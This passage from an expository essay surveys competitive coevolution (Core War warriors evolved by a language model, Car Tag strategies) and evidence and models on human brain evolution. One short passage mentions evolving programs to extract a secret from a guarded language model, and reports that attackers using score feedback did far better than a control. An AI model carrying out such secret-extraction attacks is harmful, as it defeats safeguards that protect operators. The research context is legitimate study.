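Many experiments produced much less. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe cycling as the most common outcome of competitive coevolution. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied such failures in 2001 using games in which each player is only a number or a pair of numbers, which makes real improvement easy to see. Suppose two players compare the position where their numbers are closest, and the higher number wins. Then (1, 6) beats (4, 5) and (4, 5) beats (2, 4) on the second number, but (2, 4) beats (1, 6) on the first, so the three form a loop, as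 in rock-paper-scissors.

Disengagement happens when one side wins so thoroughly that selection stops. If all of Hillis's tests had become too hard for any network, every network would have scored zero, and a nearly correct one would have had no advantage over a useless one. In one of Sims's runs, one species reached the cube early and the other never challenged it effectively. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) note the same problem in self-play in *Foundation Model Self-Play*. One remedy is to reward tests for beating some opponents and not others, which keeps the tests near the limit of what the other side can do.

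Mediocre stability is harder to spot because the two sides look well matched. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack wrote about "mediocre stable states" in 1998. For example, a population of cautious programs might draw every game, scoring 0.5. A program with a half-formed attack scores 0.4 against them, and one with a fully formed attack would score 0.7. If mutation can reach the full attack only through the half-formed one, selection removes the programs with the half-formed attack, and the population keeps drawing.

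In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a check, similar to the time-shift test, to tell such failures from steady improvement. They played the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier generation. On a chart, steady progress appears as wins against all earlier opponents, and cycling appears as alternating bands of wins and losses.

A player that beats all its ancestors may still lose to an opponent it has never faced. Simione and Nolfi therefore distinguish three kinds of progress: local progress against current competitors, historical progress against those from earlier generations, and global progress against new ones. They found no evidence of long-term global progress in the experiments published before theirs.

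### Digital Red Queen

Hobbyists have written programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984, for decades, so there is a large stock of unfamiliar opponents to test new programs against. The programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. The computer runs one instruction from each in turn, and the last warrior running wins. A warrior's process dies if it runs a certain kind of instruction, so a warrior can win by scattering that instruction through memory. It can also copy itself to many places, or search for the enemy before attacking.

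In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, mutate them. The model received a manual for the programming language, an existing warrior, and an instruction to change the warrior in ways that might improve it, but it did not see the results of the battles. At every time step the surviving warriors shared a fixed amount of fitness, so a warrior gained by living longer and by eliminating rivals.

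In the first round of each run, the system evolved a warrior to beat one starting opponent. In every later round, it evolved a new champion against the earlier champions, which stayed fixed, with all of them fighting in the same memory. Within a round, the system sorted warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they touched, and kept the best warrior in each cell. This protected unusual designs that were not yet strong. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the champions were clearly weaker.

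The baseline was one round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 per cent of the human ones on average. After evolution, at least one of the specialists beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human warriors. A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average, because each had mostly adapted to the fixed opponent it evolved against.

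Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 multi-round lineages from different starting opponents and measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human warriors that it beat or tied. Generality rose over the rounds. One evolved warrior beat about 80 per cent of the human warriors and tied another 4 per cent. Selection never used results against the human warriors, so these results are evidence of global progress in Simione and Nolfi's sense, and better evidence than wins over a lineage's own ancestors.

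The researchers also varied how many earlier champions each new one had to face. Raising this number from one to ten cut the number of three-champion loops by 77 per cent. Some of this drop follows from the set-up. If every champion beat all its predecessors one against one, there could be no loops, so selecting for something close to that will remove most of them.

Generality increased in Digital Red Queen at every history length, even when each champion had to face only the one before it. This seems to conflict with the Avida result, in which a bare chain of adaptations achieved nothing. One possible reason is that each round of Digital Red Queen began with all the earlier champions in its grid as raw material, so their designs remained available even when they were no longer opponents.

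### Growth or convergence

The 96 lineages also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its fitness against every human-written warrior in the collection, and these profiles grew more similar over the rounds even though the lineages had started from different opponents. They compare this with convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

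Behaviour also changed more slowly within each lineage as the rounds went by, partly because the method keeps adding to the set of opponents each champion faces. The second champion faces one or two opponents, so adding another changes its problem a great deal, but the newest of a hundred opponents would change it by about 1 per cent. In Avida, by contrast, the mixture of parasites could change as fast as the hosts did.

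The results suggest slow convergence on one general way of fighting more than open-ended growth. An observer who had studied the early champions would find the behaviour of later ones increasingly predictable, so novelty as Hughes and colleagues define it would fade. Kumar and colleagues add that the convergence is weak and appears only in statistics across many runs, and that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds according to their fitted curve.

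Kumar and colleagues' measurements would also miss some kinds of growth. Generality cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a warrior that beats every human program could keep improving against other evolved warriors without raising its score. Two warriors with the same results against the human collection might also fight quite differently. Core War can in principle run any computation, which leaves room for new strategies, but the experiment limits each warrior to 100 instructions. Every champion also has the same task, outlasting its rivals, which rewards a robust all-round design. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time, so that old opponents adapt as well.

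### When a language model writes the strategies

Dharna and colleagues had earlier used the language model GPT-4o to write competing programs for Car Tag, a chase on an open plane. The pursuer is faster but turns in wide curves, while the evader can turn instantly. Each program sets a player's direction at every step, and GPT-4o rewrites it based on its score against an opponent. GPT-4o can replace a simple rule with a search algorithm in a single rewrite, whereas a random mutation can only alter a few instructions.

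Dharna and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to keep:

- The plain version holds one pursuer and one evader and keeps trying to improve them.
- The novelty version stores every strategy that the model judges to be new, however badly it plays.
- The combined version stores new strategies too, but when a strategy resembles an old one, only the better of the two survives.

In an added control, the model received an old strategy and wrote a new one without seeing any scores. Each method produced 250 strategies per side.

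The novelty and combined versions covered the widest range of strategies, including Kalman filters, which estimate a moving object's position from noisy data, and evaders that invented imaginary targets to hide beside. The combined version scored highest on a measure of both range and quality. Its best pursuers were at least as good as the human-designed ones, and its best evader matched the strongest human-designed one.

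The control also produced excellent pursuers, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the champions of the different methods. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to solve the problem in training, since textbooks and public code cover this kind of control problem thoroughly. In Car Tag, competition may have added little to the quality of the best strategies, although the choice of which strategies to keep affected their variety.

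The other test was a text game in which one program tries to extract a secret from a guarded language model. The versions that saw their scores did far better than the control, but the attackers faced fixed defences, so the gain came from feedback rather than from an adapting opponent. Core War shows more clearly what selection can add to a language model's knowledge, because GPT-4.1 mini could hardly write a competent warrior unaided.

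## Comparative and fossil evidence on why human brains grew

Zaman and colleagues could rerun evolution in Avida with the parasites frozen or removed. Human brains evolved only once, so researchers have to compare living species and study fossil skulls.

### How much brains grew and what they cost

Australopiths, upright-walking relatives of humans who lived about three million years ago, had brains of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. People today average about 1,350, three times as much. The growth was uneven. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) places a particularly rapid rise between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago.

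Bodies also grew, but not nearly enough to explain the growth in brains. Over the past two million years, average body weight in most species of the human genus, *Homo*, rose from about 50 to about 70 kilograms. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reports that brain size among primates increases roughly as body mass to the power 0.56. On that scaling, a body 40 per cent heavier would have a brain only about 21 per cent larger. Some branches of the genus did not follow the trend towards larger brains. *Homo naledi* in southern Africa and *Homo floresiensis* in Indonesia both lived within the past 400,000 years with brains not much larger than an australopith's.

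The human brain uses about 20 per cent of an adult's resting energy, about 52 per cent of an infant's, and about 66 per cent at its peak in childhood. An explanation of why human brains grew larger over evolution therefore has to cover both the benefit that outweighed this energy use and the source of the extra energy.

### Rivalry or cognitive load

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of group life were the main pressure for large primate and human brains. Its proponents disagree about whether those demands amount to an arms race.

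In 1966 the primatologist Alison Jolly pointed out that some lemurs live in troops much like those of monkeys but are far worse at handling objects. She concluded that primate society came before primate intelligence and shaped it. Her argument does not depend on rivals adapting to each other.

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made rivalry central to his account of how intelligence evolved. He compared social life to chess, in which a player must allow for an opponent who is also planning. If better planners have more offspring, each generation faces cleverer opponents than the last, an arms race within the species that Humphrey likened to a ratchet.

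Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named this line of thought "Machiavellian intelligence" in 1988. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2017) describes tactical deception as the idea's defining criterion. For example, a young baboon fleeing from adults may stop and stare into the distance as if it had seen a predator. Successful deception gives others a reason to get better at detecting it, so this version also implies an arms race.

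Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, from the 1990s, relies on cognitive load instead. Primate groups hold together through lasting bonds, and members must keep track of who is allied with whom. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225. A monkey in a larger group needs more mental capacity even if its companions are not getting cleverer.

The biologist Richard Alexander made the strongest claim for an arms race, arguing that human ancestors became so good at dealing with predators and food shortages that their main danger came from other humans. Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed the idea in 2005, stressing competition between coalitions, in which a person could gain both by outwitting rivals and by cooperating better with allies. This would explain why the arms race went so much further in humans than in other primates, which were still limited mainly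 by hunger and predators.

Dunbar and Shultz object that the Machiavellian hypothesis doesn't explain why animals stay in groups where others exploit them. Hoofed animals that gather on rich pastures have many chances to exploit one another, yet they have not evolved Machiavellian behaviour or large brains. Competition also tends to break groups up unless some other pressure holds them together. Alexander argued that hostile neighbouring groups supplied that pressure.

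### Foraging, culture and energy

Foraging hypotheses attribute larger brains to the difficulty of finding food. Fruit is less predictable than leaves in where and when it appears, so a fruit-eater may need a better memory. Other versions stress new foods and new ways of getting them. Dunbar and Shultz note that most primate species show no such innovation and a few show a lot, which makes innovation a poor explanation for brain sizes that vary gradually across the order.

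According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals learn from one another. Dunbar and Shultz find this more convincing for humans than for other primates, but they doubt that it explains early brain growth. Toolmaking stayed the same for very long periods, and its history does not match the growth of the braincase well.

Energy hypotheses explain how a lineage could fuel a large brain. More meat or cooked food could supply the energy without making a larger brain more useful. Dunbar and Shultz therefore treat energy as a constraint that a lineage must overcome if some other pressure favors a large brain. On this view, evidence for a better diet is compatible with any of the social hypotheses.

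### How comparative tests work

A comparative test treats each species as a data point and fits an equation such as

log(brain) = *a* + *b* log(body) + *c* log(group size) + *d* × fruit + error,

where "fruit" is 1 for fruit-eaters and 0 for other species. Body mass alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in Grabowski and colleagues' analyses, so the hypotheses compete to explain the remainder. The coefficient *c* gives a proportional effect. If *c* is 0.04, doubling the group multiplies the expected brain size by 2^0.04, or about 1.03.

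Related species are not independent data points. Suppose twenty species of leaf-eating monkey inherited small brains from one leaf-eating ancestor. An ordinary regression would count twenty cases of leaf-eating occurring with small brains, although the combination evolved only once. The usual correction is phylogenetic generalised least squares, which treats species' deviations from the regression line as correlated in proportion to the evolutionary history they share.

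Even the corrected method usually assumes that brains adapt instantly when a species changes its diet or social life. Grabowski and colleagues instead modelled brain size as drifting at random while selection pulls it towards an optimum set by the species' way of life, and they estimated the strength of that pull from the data. In their model, a species that recently switched to eating leaves can still have a brain close to its ancestors' size.

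### Group size against diet

Dunbar's 1992 analysis of 38 primate genera compared average group size with the neocortex ratio *R*, the volume of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer, much of which deals with perception and planning) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Group size rose roughly as 1.24 × *R*^3.39. For the human ratio of about 4.1, the formula gives a group of about 148, the origin of "Dunbar's number". No other primate has such a high ratio, so this figure is an extrapolation.

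*Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) refitted Dunbar's model, which predicts group size from neocortex size, with more data and a correction for shared ancestry. The predicted human group size fell to 22, with a 95 per cent prediction interval from 0.000001 to about 310 million. Group size and neocortex size may still be related among primates, but the relationship gives no useful prediction of human group size.

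DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared whole-brain size across 144 primate species, a much larger sample than earlier studies had used. After allowing for body size and ancestry, they found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, possibly because finding fruit takes more intelligence or because fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs.

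Wartel and colleagues found that such results depend heavily on the data and the choice of predictors. They fitted models with all 63 combinations of six predictors to data on 40 primate species, including female body weight in every model. Each of the six predictors appeared in 32 models. The table shows how often four of them were statistically significant.

| Predictor | Whole brain (out of 32) | Neocortex (out of 32) |
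|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 | 0 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 | 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 | 6 |
| Rate of innovation | 0 | 0 |

With these data, a researcher who measured whole brains would usually conclude that diet mattered, while one who measured the neocortex would conclude that female group size did. Wartel and colleagues also reran DeCasien and colleagues' analysis and found that the effect of fruit lost significance when they pooled several sources for the predictors, while group size became significant when they used other brain measurements. They conclude that the evidence does not justify singling out any of the hypotheses they examined. Significance is a crude criterion here, because a real but modest effect can easily gain or lose significance when there are only 40 species and the predictors overlap.

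Later studies with more species found effects of both diet and sociality. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared models for 83 primate species. A model with dietary breadth, the number of kinds of food a species eats, fitted whole-brain size better than one with social measures alone. But three of their five best models also included group size or a rating of social cohesion. Doubling group size was associated with a brain only about 3 per cent larger. For the neocortex, the best model included diet and home range but no social measure, the opposite of Wartel and colleagues' result. Chambers and colleagues found no support for the social brain hypothesis among 85 carnivore species.

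Grabowski and colleagues' best model of brain size in 128 primate species combined diet, mating system and group size, which together explained about a third of the variation left after accounting for body size. A change in mating system had one of the largest effects. In some species, one male's range overlaps those of several females who live apart, while in others several males and females live together and mate with one another. Over the 73 million years of the primate family tree, the second system would, in this model, lead to a relative brain size about three times as large as the first.

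Doubling group size, by contrast, predicted a 2.7 per cent decrease in brain size over the same period, apparently because larger groups went with smaller brains among lemurs and their relatives. The kind of relationships in a group therefore seems to matter more than the number of members. This fits both rivalry and the load of tracking relationships, since a group with several breeding males has more competitors for mates and more relationships to follow.

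Grabowski and colleagues interpret the effect of diet to mean that eating leaves reduced brain size, because leaves require a large digestive system that competes with the brain for energy. DeCasien and colleagues' result suggested instead that eating fruit increased brain size.

### Separating company from competition

Different skills rely on different parts of the brain, so researchers can also look for the effects of social life and foraging in particular regions. Bouret, Paradis and colleagues (2024), in *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates*, measured two regions in 16 species: the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, which contributes to thinking about one's own thoughts and other people's, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which contributes to working memory and planning.

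Bouret and colleagues found that the distance a species travelled each day, a stand-in for the difficulty of foraging, predicted the size of both the frontal pole and the dorsolateral region. Population density, a stand-in for social difficulty, predicted the size of the frontal pole about as strongly, but its effect on the dorsolateral region was weaker and fell just short of significance. Laboratory studies of the two regions would suggest a difference in this direction. However, the size of each region had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the whole brain, and the effects of travel and density disappeared when the researchers controlled for whole-brain volume.

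Population density and group size measure how many others an animal lives among, but they are poor measures of how fiercely those animals compete. African mole-rats help separate group size from competition because some species live alone and others in large, stable colonies, while all burrow and eat underground plant parts. In the most social species, usually one pair breeds and most of the offspring stay as helpers. Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues (2018), in *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains in eusocial African mole-rats*, measured brain volumes and counted neurons in 11 species.

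Kverková and colleagues found no measure of brain capacity that increased with sociality. Solitary species had more neurons in the forebrain, and the number of neurons in the cortex fell as group size rose. This counts against the idea that group living or pair bonding alone enlarges the brain. A helper that cannot breed gains little by outwitting its relatives, so they suggest that social life selects for larger brains only when it includes Machiavellian competition.

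The mole-rat result is what we would expect if competition matters more than group living, but the evidence is indirect. Kverková and colleagues did not measure competition, and solitary species also have larger bodies. Colony members might also need less individual brainpower because they share information, as the distributed cognition hypothesis proposes.

### Fossil tests of climate and steady selection

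Will and colleagues tested whether climate explains differences in brain size within the human genus. They combined 166 brain-size estimates from fossils of the past million years with a computer reconstruction of the climate at each place and time. Differences between Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and earlier *Homo* from the Middle Pleistocene accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in brain size. Long-term variability in rainfall explained only about another 5 per cent. Brains were smaller where rainfall varied more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if unpredictable climates selected for larger brains.

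The test could reliably detect moderate effects of average temperature and rainfall, but had little power to detect effects of long-term variability. It also measured climate's effect after allowing for differences between the three groups, so it cannot show what caused those differences. Will and colleagues did not test social factors, and the weak climate effects are not evidence that rivalry drove brain growth instead.

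If rivalry kept pushing brain size up, fossils might show a steady trend. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, looked for one by recording the positions of landmarks on the outside of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. From these positions they calculated overall size and the main ways in which skull shape varied. They then arranged the skulls into two sequences, one with six groups leading to living people and one with five groups leading to the later Neanderthals.

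Hubbe and Harvati fitted six models of how the average skull changed from one group to the next:

- Under gradual directional selection, steps tend to go one way.
- Under neutral drift, steps are as likely to go one way as the other.
- Under stasis, the average fluctuates around a fixed value.
- Strict stasis is a tighter version, which they interpret as strong selection against change.
- In another model, selection pulls the average towards an optimum.
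- Under punctuated equilibrium, rapid change separates long stable periods.

The models were compared by Akaike weights, which divide the support among them after penalising those with more parameters. For the measure of shape that captured the taller and broader braincase of *Homo sapiens*, drift received a weight of 0.96 and gradual directional selection 0.04. For overall size, stasis received 0.84 and directional selection 0.001. Directional selection also had little support in the Neanderthal sequence.

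These weights depend heavily on the penalty for extra parameters. Before Hubbe and Harvati applied it, directional selection fitted better on the measures that showed a trend. The directional model has one more parameter than drift, the average step, and the penalty for each extra parameter is large when there are only six groups. Under the standard small-sample correction, a model with three parameters must make the data about 150 times as probable as a model with two to get the same weight.

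The earliest group in the Neanderthal sequence consisted of only two skulls. When Hubbe and Harvati removed it, the best models became those with a pull towards an optimum or with punctuated equilibrium. They acknowledge that they may lack the data to test these more complex models properly. Their landmarks are on the outside of the skull, which only approximates the size and shape of the brain, and they could not correct for body size.

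An arms race can escalate in bursts when conditions change, so it need not produce a steady trend. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when constraints eased, perhaps because meat and cooking supplied more energy. In the simple model of an arms race, rivals can escalate a trait further when it becomes easier to support, so rivalry and easier access to energy could have worked together.

### Whether brains have shrunk

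In Hubbe and Harvati's data, skull size decreases in later and recent *Homo sapiens*, but researchers disagree about whether brains have shrunk in recent millennia. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed nearly 1,000 skulls in 2021 and estimated that a decline began about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others, and drew a comparison with ants.

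In 2022, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski challenged the claim by DeSilva and colleagues that human brains had shrunk. More than half of the skulls in the original data came from the past century. Only 23 came from the period most relevant to the claim, and those were from places as far apart as England, China and Mali. Villmoare and Grabowski's reanalysis found no decline and suggested that brain size had been stable for about 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk and that the open questions were when and why.

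If brains did shrink while societies were growing, it would be hard to argue that larger societies always require larger brains. An arms race could allow a decline, because a trait may shrink when it takes more resources to maintain or contributes less to winning. Smaller bodies could also explain part of any decrease.

### What comparisons across species cannot show

Dunbar and Shultz stress that nearly all the evidence on primate brain evolution is correlational. Species with complex social lives may have large brains because social life selected for them, or because large brains made complex social lives possible. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* concludes that body size changed before brain size. In monkeys and apes, brains then grew beyond the size expected for their bodies. The paper connects this extra growth with social skills, but the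 order in which body and brain changed does not show when social life changed.

A correlation between diet and brain size does not rule out an arms race. In the cost model, evenly matched rivals stop growing their trait at 1/(4*c*), where *c* measures its cost. Suppose rivalry is equally fierce in two species, but *c* is 0.1 for a fruit-eater and 0.125 for a leaf-eater. Their traits settle at 2.5 and 2.0. In a regression across many such species, diet would explain all the differences in brain size and rivalry none, even though the trait would be zero without rivalry.

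A correlation with group size would not establish an arms race either, because Dunbar's hypothesis predicts the same correlation just from the demands of tracking relationships. Measures of deception bear more directly on the Machiavellian hypothesis, and Dunbar and Shultz report that the frequency of deception rises with relative neocortex size. But this correlation could also arise because larger brains make deception possible.

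If Alexander and Flinn are right, the most intense part of the arms race took place only among human ancestors, so other primates would show little sign of it and human evolution would be the only case. DeCasien and her co-authors concede, in a summary for TheScienceBreaker, that it is harder to tell what first drove human brain growth. They think diet may have mattered at least as much as social life, and that selection for hunting and cooking skills may have come first.

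Showing that social skill evolved in a runaway arms race would require evidence that gains in one generation made such skill more valuable in the next. Fossil skulls preserve approximate brain size, but not how socially skilled people were or how much they gained from it. Biologists can pit frozen bacteria and phages from different periods against each other, but nobody can do this with ancient humans.

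## Mathematical models of human brain expansion

Researchers can simulate a simplified version of human evolution with and without rivalry to see whether brains grow. Any such model needs to include both the drawbacks and the benefits of a larger brain. Published models differ mostly in the benefits. In these models, a larger brain may help its owner win mates, decide when to cooperate, store what others know, or find food.

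### Tricks for winning mates

Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose published a model of the Machiavellian hypothesis in 2006. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes it before presenting a new model. In the 2006 model, males compete for mates. Very rarely, a male invents a trick that makes him a better competitor, and other males may learn it from him. Their chance of learning it depends on how complex the trick is and on two inherited traits, memory capacity and learning ability. Both traits lower survival, which represents the disadvantages of a larger brain, and no male has either trait at the start.

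For a long time very little changes. A slightly better memory has drawbacks for a male and almost no benefit, because there are hardly any tricks to learn. Eventually a useful trick spreads and starts a feedback loop. The more tricks are in circulation, the more useful a good memory becomes, and males with better memories keep more tricks in circulation. Gavrilets and Vose call this phase a "cognitive explosion". Brain size levels off once the drawbacks of further growth outweigh the mating advantage.

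In this model, the reward comes from rivalry, but the growing stock of learned tricks drives the runaway brain expansion. Markov and Markov therefore class it as a simple case of "cultural drive", in which culture selects for better learners, who then build up more culture. Any useful skill that is hard to learn could replace the tricks.

### Culture that serves the individual or the group

Markov and Markov built a simulation to compare the two kinds of skill. Groups share 3,000 units of food a year in proportion to their hunting effort, which depends on their members' combined hunting skill. If one group's effort is 2,000 and the other's is 4,000, they get 1,000 and 2,000 units. Members then divide the catch according to how good each is at tricks. A new hunting skill raises the group's catch, while a new trick only raises its user's share. People invent both kinds of skill and learn them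 from one another, along with some useless habits. A brain starts at 20 units and grows by one for each unit of memory that learned behaviours take up. Parents use two units of food on a child for each unit of its brain.

When people could learn only tricks and all lived in a single group, brains grew, stopped growing and then shrank a little. They stopped growing because a large memory takes years to fill, so extra capacity stayed empty for more of a person's life while the burden of maintaining it kept rising. They then shrank because simple tricks, which anyone with a little free memory can learn, spread more easily than elaborate ones. As tricks became simpler, each took up less memory, and people no longer had time to learn enough of them to fill a large memory. Average skill at tricks continued to rise even as brains shrank, so brain size was a poor guide to ability.

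Competition between groups limited this growth. Tricks do not increase a group's catch, and larger brains slow its reproduction, so groups that kept their brains small had the advantage. With hunting skills alone, competition between groups increased brain size instead. Brains stayed small in a single group, which already took all the available food, but when 55 to 65 small groups competed, brains grew larger than they ever did with tricks alone. With both kinds of skill available, brains grew at every level of competition between groups.

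Markov and Markov then made reliable learning require up to 30 extra units of brain. Runaway growth failed to start when people had only tricks and competition between groups was strong, but it still started in most other conditions, and brains became much larger than before. Memory that requires extra brain favours simple skills, which reduce the need for memory, whereas learning that requires extra brain does not penalise complex skills in particular. Markov and Markov suggest that language is an adaptation of this second kind, one that requires extra brain but passes on complicated ideas easily.

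The sizes are in arbitrary units, and Markov and Markov chose many settings to make evolution fast enough to simulate. Their simulated people also cannot improve a skill or build on it. Cultural development slows over time in the simulation, whereas it sped up in the history of *Homo*.

### Contests between groups

Richard Alexander proposed that rivalry between groups was central to human brain evolution. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, compared such rivalry with struggles against nature. In "us versus nature" games, such as defence against predators, a group's chance of success depends on its own effort. In "us versus them" games, its share of the resources depends on its effort relative to other groups' effort. In both, members share the reward equally, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others.

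A group's achievement depends on its members' effort and their collaborative ability, α. When *n* members each put in effort *x*, the group achieves *n*^α × *x*. Eight people therefore achieve as much as one person when α is 0, eight times as much when α is 1, and about 28 times as much when α is 1.6. Each unit of α above a baseline lowers fitness by a fraction *s*.

In contests between groups, the model predicts that α will settle at 1/*s* − (*n* − 1)/ln *n*. For groups of eight, this is about 1.6 at a cost of 0.2. At a cost of 0.4 it is negative, which means the ability stays at its baseline. Simulations at both costs agreed with these predictions. The result is also negative for groups of 20 at a cost of 0.2. Collaboration is harder to evolve in larger groups, probably because one member's extra ability has less effect on the group's average.

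In Gavrilets's model, collaborative ability rose when groups worked against nature only if costs and groups were small, benefits were large and people already collaborated fairly well. It rose under a much broader range of conditions when groups competed with each other, because a group's rivals can always work harder than it does. Gavrilets concludes that the ability probably evolved first through conflict between groups and that people later used it against nature. The race in the model is in collaborative ability, his proxy for social intelligence, rather than in brain size, and it stops at a fixed level.

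### Deciding when to cooperate

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated rivalry between two partners who meet repeatedly and each choose to cooperate or defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two games they used, each partner gets 6 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator 1. In the other, the snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector scores more points than also defecting, so some cooperation persists even when partners meet only once.

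Each individual's decisions came from a small neural network that received both players' payoffs from the previous round. Mutations could add or remove nodes, up to ten for calculation and ten for memory. An individual with no nodes of either kind always cooperated or always defected. McNally and colleagues used the number of nodes as their measure of intelligence, and each node lowered fitness. Fifty individuals played one another in each generation for 50,000 generations, and the researchers repeated the simulation ten times for each game.

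Selection for intelligence, measured as the covariance between fitness and number of nodes within a generation, was strongest while cooperation was emerging. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows why. Two players using tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, earn 60 points each, while two constant defectors earn 20 each. When the two types meet, the tit-for-tat player earns 19 and the defector 25. Leaving aside the cost of nodes, tit-for-tat does better on average once it makes up about 3 per cent of the population. It needs some calculation and memory, so extra nodes are worth having at this stage.

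The advantage can disappear once cooperation is common. Among tit-for-tat players, an individual that always cooperates earns the same 60 points and has none deducted for nodes. Such individuals spread, and a defector can then earn 70 points from each of them, so cooperation collapses and the cycle can start again.

McNally and colleagues also found signs of a Machiavellian arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence was stronger when more individuals used strategies that responded to their partner's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was stronger when more individuals used tit-for-tat and similar strategies, but only when at least half of all moves were cooperative. Some networks recognised constant defectors and stopped cooperating with them, while others cooperated at first and then switched to defection. No single strategy drove the race, and each change in the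 population could change the best reply to it. The same kind of shifting objective makes self-play hard to exhaust.

The correlations behind this claim were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.55, and a correlation with selection in one generation is weaker evidence than continuous growth in the networks would be. McNally and colleagues also note the "closed nature" of their model, in which individuals can only cooperate or defect in a single social task. They suggest that greater intelligence could make new behaviours possible, such as choosing partners or punishing cheats, and so keep the race going, but they did not simulate this. The 20-node limit on network size would also have stopped any longer race.

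### Brains that grow with available knowledge

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, assume that brains evolved to store useful knowledge of any kind, whether about food, tools or deceiving others. In their simulation, brain size limits how much an individual can know. An individual with brain size *b* and no knowledge has a death risk of *b*²/10,000, which is 25 per cent at size 50 and 100 per cent at size 100. Knowledge lowers that risk and improves the chances of having children. Groups that know more can support more members.

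Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups, each starting with 10 members, for 200,000 generations. In their model, people learn alone or by copying, and at first everyone learns alone. A solitary learner's knowledge depends on their brain size, while a copier's depends on what the teacher knows and how much is lost in copying.

In the model, brains stop growing over generations when parents know too little to fill a larger one. A child born with a larger brain than its parents then gains nothing from the extra capacity by copying them, and the burden of a larger brain rises faster than its size. If copying becomes less accurate or useful knowledge disappears, the model predicts that brains will shrink.

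In a few runs, culture accumulated until it passed what individuals could plausibly work out alone. The threshold was a chance below 0.1 per cent that someone with an average brain would discover the group's average level of knowledge unaided. This take-off usually required four conditions:

- Copying had to be very accurate. If everyone began as a solitary learner, it had to be nearly perfect, but accuracy above 85 per cent was often enough if everyone began as a copier.
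- Ancestors had to be good at learning alone, so that there was something worth copying.
- Knowledge had to improve survival substantially.
- People who knew more could have only slightly more children than others.

The last condition counts against rivalry within groups as the cause. Strong competition to have children produced larger brains at first, but through solitary learning. The competition also reduced the variety in people's tendency to copy, and many populations died out. This seems to conflict with Markov and Markov's model, in which selfish tricks set off a runaway most easily in a single group. One likely reason is that their standard simulation began with people who copied perfectly. Rivalry may speed up cultural learning that already exists but make it harder for that learning to evolve in the first place.

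The model of Muthukrishna and colleagues also gives a different reason for the link between brain size and group size. Larger groups hold more knowledge, which supports both larger brains and larger groups. The model does not require individuals to track relationships or outwit rivals. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on copying and 0.42 among those that relied mainly on learning by themselves.

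### A model that predicts kilograms

Because these models measure brains in arbitrary units or count nodes, they can't show that their mechanisms would produce a human-sized brain rather than one half or twice that size. Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a model in 2018 that predicts brain and body mass in kilograms. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the model, in which a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A kilogram of brain needs 313 megajoules a year for maintenance, and a kilogram of ordinary body tissue needs 30. A 1.3-kilogram brain therefore needs as much energy for maintenance as about 14 kilograms of ordinary tissue. In return, the brain stores skills for obtaining energy.

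In González-Forero and Gardner's model, individuals face four kinds of challenge in obtaining energy: alone against the environment, with a partner against the environment, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The mixture that gave adult brain and body sizes closest to those of *Homo sapiens* was 60 per cent solitary challenges against the environment, 30 per cent cooperative challenges against the environment and 10 per cent competition between groups. For Neanderthals it was 80 per cent solitary and 20 per cent cooperative challenges against the environment.

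The shares describe the mix of challenges people face, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. Cooperation makes brains smaller in this model, because people can rely on a partner's skill and put less energy into their own brains. Its 30 per cent share therefore cannot mean that it caused 30 per cent of the growth. Neanderthals evolve larger brains in the model because they solve more problems alone, and solitary challenges by themselves are enough for the model to produce a brain of Neanderthal size.

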